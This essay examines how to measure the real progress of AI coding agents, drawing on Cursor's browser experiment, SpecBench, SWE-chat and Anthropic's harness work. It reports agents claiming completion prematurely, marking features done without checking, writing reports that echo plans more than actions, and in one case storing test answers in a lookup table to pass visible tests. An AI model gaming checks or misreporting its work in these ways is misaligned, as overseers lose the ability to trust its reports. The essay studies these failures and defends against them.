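Two days after Lin's announcement, a blogger tried to compile the browser, which means turning its code into a program that can run. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports that the attempt ended with 34 errors. The blogger couldn't find a version among the last 100 that compiled cleanly, and recent changes had been merged even though the project's automated checks were failing. The post acknowledges that Cursor had never explicitly claimed the browser worked.

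On January 19, the independent researcher Simon Willison had more success, using build instructions that Cursor had just added. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a post with the same title as Lin's, Willison (2026) reports that the browser opened and displayed Google's home page and his own site. Both pages were legible and mostly correct but had obvious faults, such as a huge plus icon near Google's search button.

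The failed build had made the browser look further from working than it was, because a single error in a million lines can stop a program from compiling. Cursor had deliberately let agents submit code with small errors, which other agents usually fixed soon afterwards. Lin's follow-up article, *Towards self-driving codebases*, explains that when Cursor required every change to be perfect, one small mistake could hold up the whole project while many agents tried to fix it at once. Lin concludes that such a project needs a separate "green" branch, where an agent regularly takes a copy of the code and repairs it before release.

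During the project, agents were unreliable at judging whether work was finished. Early on, Claude Opus 4.5 often announced success when it was far from finished. Cursor later removed the judge agent because the other agents seemed good enough at following instructions to the end. But the lead agent in that version sometimes claimed completion too early. Lin thinks it had too many jobs, including deciding whether the work was done.

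A successful build didn't show that the browser was complete either. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview from a few days later, reports that JavaScript, which makes many web pages interactive, didn't work yet. One agent had switched it off while others were still building it. Lin said that Cursor had never meant the browser for everyday use, but anyone who judged it by those first two legible pages could easily have missed that such a large part was unfinished.

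## Which measures of progress are hardest to distort?

The Cursor browser had more than a million lines of code when a blogger tried and failed to compile it, so its line count was nearly useless as a measure of progress. A measure that is hard to distort has four properties:

- It comes from the work itself. Somebody counts, runs or inspects what the agent made, instead of relying on the work report.
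- Work counts only after an outside check, by a person or program that didn't do the work.
- It falls when work comes back. If a finished task turns out to be faulty, progress drops.
- Faking it costs more than earning it.

The effort needed to fake progress depends partly on how many fakes get through. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, attempts to cheat used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task. Agents tried to cheat at least once on 15 of the 20 audited tasks, but none of the attempts earned credit.

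Suppose faking a result takes a fifth as much effort as doing the work. If a check catches nine fakes in ten, an agent needs ten attempts on average to get one accepted, which takes twice as much effort as doing the work. If the check catches only half of them, the agent needs two attempts on average, or 40% of the effort. A stricter check can therefore protect a measure even when each fake takes little effort.

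### Counts of activity

The most common measures of agents' progress do badly on these criteria:

| Measure | Comes from the work itself? | Outside check? | Falls when work comes back? | Costly to fake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Yes | No | No, repairs usually add lines | No |
| Pull requests opened | Partly | No, review comes later | No, each repair adds another | No |
| Tasks closed | Only if someone inspects the work before closing the task | Only if someone else closes it | Only if the team reopens the old task | Depends on the check |
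| Agent's own percent complete | No | No | Only if the agent revises its estimate | No |

The share of tasks closed is the easiest of these measures to inflate, because it depends heavily on how the team keeps its task list. Suppose the team has closed 80 of 100 tasks and users find faults in ten of them. If the team reopens those ten, progress falls to 70%. If it files ten new tasks instead, progress falls only to 73% and then rises to 82% after the repairs, although the product does no more than the original 80 tasks were meant to deliver.

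An agent's own estimate of percent complete is the weakest of the four measures. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with logs of their actions in more than 5,000 SWE-chat sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven, which isn't alarming in itself because a good summary leaves out most details. But that share was about the same whether or not the session later needed human correction, so a manager can't spot trouble by how much of the work a report covers.

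They also found that the further an agent's work departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. They didn't study percentages, but a percentage based on such a report could largely repeat the original plan, as the early status reports did in Abdel-Hamid's software projects.

Asking for evidence gives managers a better measure of progress than a bare percentage. *Verify*, a guide to working with coding agents, suggests test output or a screenshot, which people can check faster than they can repeat the test. But the agent still chooses what to show, and a screenshot of a page doesn't reveal whether its buttons work.

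### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Harvey, in *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, gives the example of a company that orders every application to deploy several times a day by the end of the year. Teams can comply by splitting one release into several, without delivering anything more.

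Coding agents often run a set of tests and change the code until the tests pass. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied how well the tests still measure progress when agents work this way. It gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small program that reads data files to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. A second, hidden set checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required. In a database task, for example, the visible tests covered joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups one at a time, while a hidden test could require all three in one query.

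The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between the two scores tended to grow with the size of the program, though size was only a rough predictor. For the worst tenth of runs, the gap widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code.

The most blatant failure was a "compiler" that couldn't compile anything new. The agent had run the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software directing the agent discarded the real compiler because the table scored higher on the visible tests, and a manager relying on those scores would have made the same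 choice.

Deliberate cheating was rare, although Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores "reward hacking". More often, agents wrote features that worked separately but failed together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. The hidden tests were also harder, so some of the gap reflects the agents' limited ability. The models date from early 2026, and stronger models had smaller gaps, so current agents would probably do better. But for someone measuring progress, the size of the error matters more than its cause, and the visible tests gave almost no indication of which programs worked.

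Showing the agents more tests didn't reliably solve the problem. When the visible tests included combinations of features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points.

An agent can distort a check even more easily if it can edit the check. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists ways to pass a test without solving the problem, such as changing the tests or the program that runs them, or looking up the original solution. A passing result doesn't show which of these happened. The safest arrangement is to keep some tests outside the agent's workspace, run them on a copy of its work, and cut off internet access when the task doesn't need it.

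Passing results are also harder to fake when tests generate new inputs. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends property tests, which take a rule that should always hold, such as that an account balance can never become negative, and try to break it with thousands of generated inputs. For replacing an old system, Osmani also recommends differential tests, which give the old and new systems the same inputs and compare the results. A program that only looks up stored answers would fail either kind of test as soon as it received an input it had no answer for. Osmani gives no figures for how many faults these tests catch. The tests also still need protection from an agent that could rewrite the rule.

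### Counting only accepted features

A stricter way to count progress is to give a feature no credit until it passes an acceptance check, and full credit once it does. If ten features are each 90% written, averaging them would put the project at 90%, while this rule puts it at 0%. The rule ignores real work, but nobody has to estimate how much of an unfinished feature is sound. Dividing the project into smaller features makes the count rise in smaller steps.

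The team also has to set the list of features in advance. If it has finished 30 of 50 features and drops ten of the others, measured progress rises from 60% to 75% without any new work. Dropping features can be sensible, but the chart should show it as a change of scope.

The check should test the whole feature. Osmani recommends end-to-end tests, which go through an application as a user would, for instance by adding an item to a cart, paying for it and reaching the confirmation page. Their results are harder to distort because, in Osmani's words, "either the whole feature works or it doesn't", whereas unit tests check small pieces of code separately and can all pass while the feature is broken.

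Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, applies this to projects that take an agent many sessions. In later sessions, an agent sometimes saw that progress had been made and declared the whole job done. To prevent this, Anthropic had a first agent turn the user's request into a list of features, each with a description of how to test it. For a copy of the claude.ai website, the list had more than 200 entries, all initially marked as failing. To test the "New Chat" button, for example, an agent had to click it and check that a new conversation opened with the welcome screen and appeared in the sidebar.

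Anthropic's feature list makes missing work visible from the start, because a feature nobody has built stays on the list as a failure. But the agents kept the list themselves, and an outside summary, also titled *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, reports that they often marked features complete without checking that they worked from end to end. According to a talk summary from AI Engineer, a conference organizer, Anthropic stored the list as JSON because its models were less likely to overwrite a file in that format. That lowers the risk of an agent changing the list, but storing the results where the agent can't edit them would remove the risk.

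Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development*, a follow-up from March 2026, describes a method in which a separate agent checks the work. Applications built with the earlier method often looked impressive but had bugs when someone tried to use them. In the new method, the building agent and an evaluator agree on what "done" means before each stage. The evaluator then clicks through the running application and fails the stage if any score falls below a fixed threshold. One stage, which included a level editor for a game-making program, had 27 criteria.

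A single agent, given a one-sentence request, built a game maker that looked plausible at first, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. Given the same request, a system with a planner and an evaluator produced playable games, though one level had a wall too high to jump over. This system cost more than 20 times as much to run. Some of the extra cost went into a more ambitious plan with 16 features, not just checking. We also can't tell from one example how much the evaluator contributed.

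The evaluator needed a lot of adjustment. In early runs, it found real problems, then judged them unimportant and approved the work. Even the improved version missed bugs in deeply nested features that it hadn't tested thoroughly. With the newer Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found the evaluator unnecessary for tasks the model could do reliably, but still useful for harder ones.

A list of accepted features catches missing work and features that fail in ordinary use. It misses faults that the listed steps don't trigger and code that works now but will be hard to change. It also misses damage to older features unless the team reruns all the earlier checks and marks any broken feature as failing.

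### Auditing a random sample

A manager who can't check every finished task thoroughly can check a random sample. Suppose agents have marked 200 of a project's 250 tasks as done, so reported progress is 80%. A reviewer picks 40 of the 200 at random, examines each one carefully, and finds that 12 need rework. The other 28, or 70%, are sound:

estimated real progress = reported progress × share of audited tasks that are sound = 80% × 70% = 56%

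The estimated progress gap is 24 points, and about 110 tasks remain instead of the 50 that the task list implies.

With only 40 tasks in the sample, the result could be off by chance. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a range from a small sample, gives a 95% range of about 55% to 82% for the share of finished tasks that are sound. Real progress is therefore between about 44% and 66%, well below 80% even at the top of the range. If the reviewer checked 80 tasks and found the same share faulty, the range would narrow to about 47% to 63%.

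An audit is hard to game if the reviewer draws the sample after the agents have handed over the work. Nobody knows which tasks the reviewer will pick, so the only way to be sure of a good result is to do all of them properly. If a team can choose the sample, or quietly repair the selected tasks first, the result is worthless as an estimate of the overall quality of the work. The reviewer also has to count a task as faulty even if the team fixes it immediately, because the unaudited tasks haven't been repaired.

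The calculation gives every task equal weight, whatever its size. If a few tasks contain most of the work, the manager could weight tasks by expected hours and audit all the largest ones. The calculation also overstates progress unless the reviewer finds every faulty task in the sample. If the reviewer misses a quarter of them, the 12 failures found imply about 16 in the sample, so only 60% of the finished tasks are sound and real progress is 48%.

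An AI judge can make an audit cheaper, but a lenient one will inflate the estimate. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a person recheck 99 claims from agents' reports after Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, had judged them. The person found support for 36 of the claims and the model for 66, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. A manager could likewise have a person recheck some of the tasks the AI judge approved.

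If a careful check takes half an hour, auditing 40 tasks takes 20 hours, and auditing all 200 takes 100. The result is available as soon as the reviewer finishes, before users run into the faults. But an audit that doesn't recreate unusual conditions, such as the missing time zone files that disabled the concert app's feature, can miss faults that appear only under those conditions.

### Planting defects

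To find out how many faults a review misses, a manager can plant some and see how many the reviewers find. Suppose someone adds 20 defects to the code without telling the reviewers. They find 15 of the 20, along with 30 real defects. If they found 75% of the real ones too:

estimated real defects = 30 / 0.75 = 40

About ten real defects would then remain. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They tag some fish, then count how many fish in a later catch have tags.

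The estimate assumes that planted and real defects are equally easy to find, which is hard to guarantee. People tend to plant defects they can think of, such as a reversed comparison, while the real ones may come from misunderstanding what the customer wanted. If the 30 real defects the reviewers found were only half of the total, another 30 remain. Planting copies of defects from the project's past makes the assumption more plausible, but it only covers defects that somebody managed to find.

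A sample of 20 also gives an imprecise estimate. By the Wilson method, 15 out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate from 53% to 89%. Even if both kinds of defect are equally easy to find, about four to 26 real defects could remain.

This method measures the review more directly than it measures the project. It doesn't measure how many tasks the remaining defects affect, or how much unwanted work there is, where the code has no defect. It also takes time to create the defects, record where they are and remove them all. The reviewing agents must not have access to that record or to the version history, which would show when someone inserted a defect.

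### Reading the revision record

Companies can also estimate hidden rework from records of past revisions. Cooper developed a method for engineering projects that issue numbered versions of each drawing or document. He estimates work quality as:

quality = 1 − (revisions in this round / releases in the previous round)

If a team revises 500 items and then issues a second revision of 350 of them, quality during the first round of revisions was 1 − 350/500 = 0.30, meaning that 30% of the revised items needed no more work. Cooper used the same measure for the quality ranges he reported for different industries.

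He estimates the rework discovery time by drawing a curve for each round of revisions, with time on the horizontal axis and the number of items issued so far on the vertical axis. The horizontal distance between neighboring curves is approximately the discovery time.

Suppose a team releases ten drawings a week, and seven of every ten come back as revisions five weeks later. The curves for releases and revisions are five weeks apart near the bottom of the chart, but the gap widens higher up because revisions accumulate more slowly than first releases. The team releases its 70th drawing in week 7 and issues its 70th revision in week 15, so the curves are eight weeks apart at that point, even though every faulty drawing waited five weeks. The manager can find the correct five-week delay by comparing the 70th revision with the 100th release, since the first 100 drawings produced those 70 revisions.

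With both numbers, a manager can estimate how much rework is still undiscovered. In the rework cycle, this amount levels off at the pace of work × (1 − quality) × discovery time. For this team, that is 10 × 0.7 × 5 = 35 drawings that look finished but aren't. The curves record when a revision was issued, not when someone found the fault, so the 35 include some drawings whose faults people have found but not finished repairing.

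This method's main weakness is that it always overrates recent work. If the team has released 500 items and issued 150 revisions so far, the formula gives a quality of 0.70, even if another 200 revisions are on the way. The manager should therefore leave out any work younger than the discovery time. If agents did most of a project's work in the past two weeks, that could leave very little to measure.

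Cooper's method comes from projects in which people formally issue each version. An agent may rewrite the same file ten times before handing it over, and those changes aren't rework in his sense. A team applying the method to agents would have to count only changes made after it accepted the work, and to separate repairs from new requirements. It would also need to adjust for the size of each revision, as Cooper did.

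Once a team labels its revisions consistently, the method takes little effort and counts rework directly. But people who know that revisions reflect badly on them can easily distort the results by combining several repairs into one revision or recording a repair as a new feature.

### Code that survives

Another measure is the share of an agent's code that people keep. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, who collected the coding sessions used in several of the studies above, calculated it in two ways:

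- coding efficiency = agent's lines that reach a commit / all lines the agent wrote
- code survival rate = agent's lines that reach a commit / agent's lines in its final version

A commit is a saved change to a project's code. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines and then rewrites 20 of them, so it has written 120 lines in total. If the developer commits 75 of the final 100, efficiency is 62.5% (75 of 120) and the survival rate is 75% (75 of 100).

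In the first release of SWE-chat, in April 2026, efficiency was 44.3%. By September, efficiency was 59.4% and the survival rate was 65.4%. Agents may have improved, but the data also changed. The number of projects grew from 205 to 707, and the share of sessions with Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%.

Most of the lost code was lines that the developer left out of the commit, which made up 29.8% of everything the agents wrote. When Baumann and colleagues examined 100 of these deletions, 92 had not reappeared in any form. Such losses aren't always failures, since an agent that tries two designs and keeps the better one might score 50% even though the experiment was worthwhile. But the data exclude sessions whose output the developer abandoned completely, so the true share of useful code is probably lower.

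A high survival rate can also mean that nobody reviewed the code carefully. In sessions where agents wrote at least 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of their lines reached a commit, compared with 55.9% when people and agents shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues can't tell whether the agents did better work or the developers were less critical. An automated scan of the commits gives some reason to suspect the developers were less critical, since it raised 0.47 security warnings per 1,000 new lines when agents wrote nearly everything and 0.15 when people and agents shared the work. A company that made survival a target would encourage developers to accept more code without reading it.

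The figures also stop at the commit, so they leave out later rework. A manager could check after one month or three to see how many of the lines are still there. But faulty code can survive because nobody has noticed the fault. All the lines of the concert app's routine that did nothing would have counted as surviving until somebody noticed the problem. Sound code may also be removed because the requirements changed.

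### Repairs after release

DORA's deployment rework rate is the share of deployments that a team didn't plan but had to make because of an incident in the live product. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) explains that DORA added it in 2024 to test whether an older measure, the share of deployments that fail, reflected the amount of rework, as it had seemed to. If one bad release needs three emergency repairs, the older measure counts one failure, while the new one counts three deployments of rework.

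Only real problems in the live product trigger these repairs, so the measure doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of whether the work was finished. But it misses faults that users haven't run into yet, and repairs that the team saves for the next planned release. The rate can also fall while the amount of rework grows. Suppose a team makes 50 deployments in one quarter, five of them emergency repairs, for a rate of 10%. In the next quarter, agents help it make 120 deployments, nine of them repairs. The rate falls to 7.5%, although the number of repairs has almost doubled, so the manager should look at the number as well as the rate.

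A team could also lower the rate by deploying trivial changes. Harvey recommends using several measures that counterbalance each other, and applying them to one application at a time. A count of features that users accept would counterbalance the rate, because trivial deployments wouldn't raise the count.

### How soon each measure helps

The measures differ in how soon they reveal a problem and in how much evidence there is that they work with agents:

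| Measure | When it is useful | Main cost | Use with agents so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted features | As each feature passes | Writing and running end-to-end checks | Anthropic has used feature lists and separate evaluators in its own builds |
| Random audit | Within days | Careful checking of the sample | Researchers have sampled agents' reports, but the progress estimate comes from general statistics |
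| Planted defects | At the end of a review | Planting, tracking and removing defects | OverclaimBench tested agents' reviews this way, but didn't estimate how many real defects remained |
| Revision record | After at least one discovery time | Consistent labels for revisions | Carried over from engineering projects done by people |
| Code survival | At each commit, or months later for a repeat check | A tool that records who wrote each line | Baumann and colleagues measured it in real agent sessions, up to the commit |
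| Deployment rework rate | After faults reach users | Labeling unplanned repairs | DORA developed it for software teams in general |

Using a measure with agents doesn't prove that it tracks real progress. Anthropic's examples show that end-to-end checks find faults in applications that look good, but they don't show how closely the number of accepted features matches the work that lasts. Baumann and colleagues likewise didn't track how much of the committed code later needed repair. The most direct evidence concerns the risk of visible tests, because Zhao and colleagues compared them with hidden tests on the same programs.

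The random audit comes closest to having all four properties, if the reviewer is independent and competent. It is also one of the earliest measures to give results, while the revision record and rework rate mostly describe decisions the manager can no longer change. Cooper reports that his clients compared one established method of tracking cost and progress to driving by the rearview mirror.

Late measures can still show whether the early ones are working. If 95% of tasks keep passing audits while emergency repairs increase, the audits are probably missing a kind of fault that users run into. The reviewer can then make the next audit cover the conditions that caused the latest repairs.
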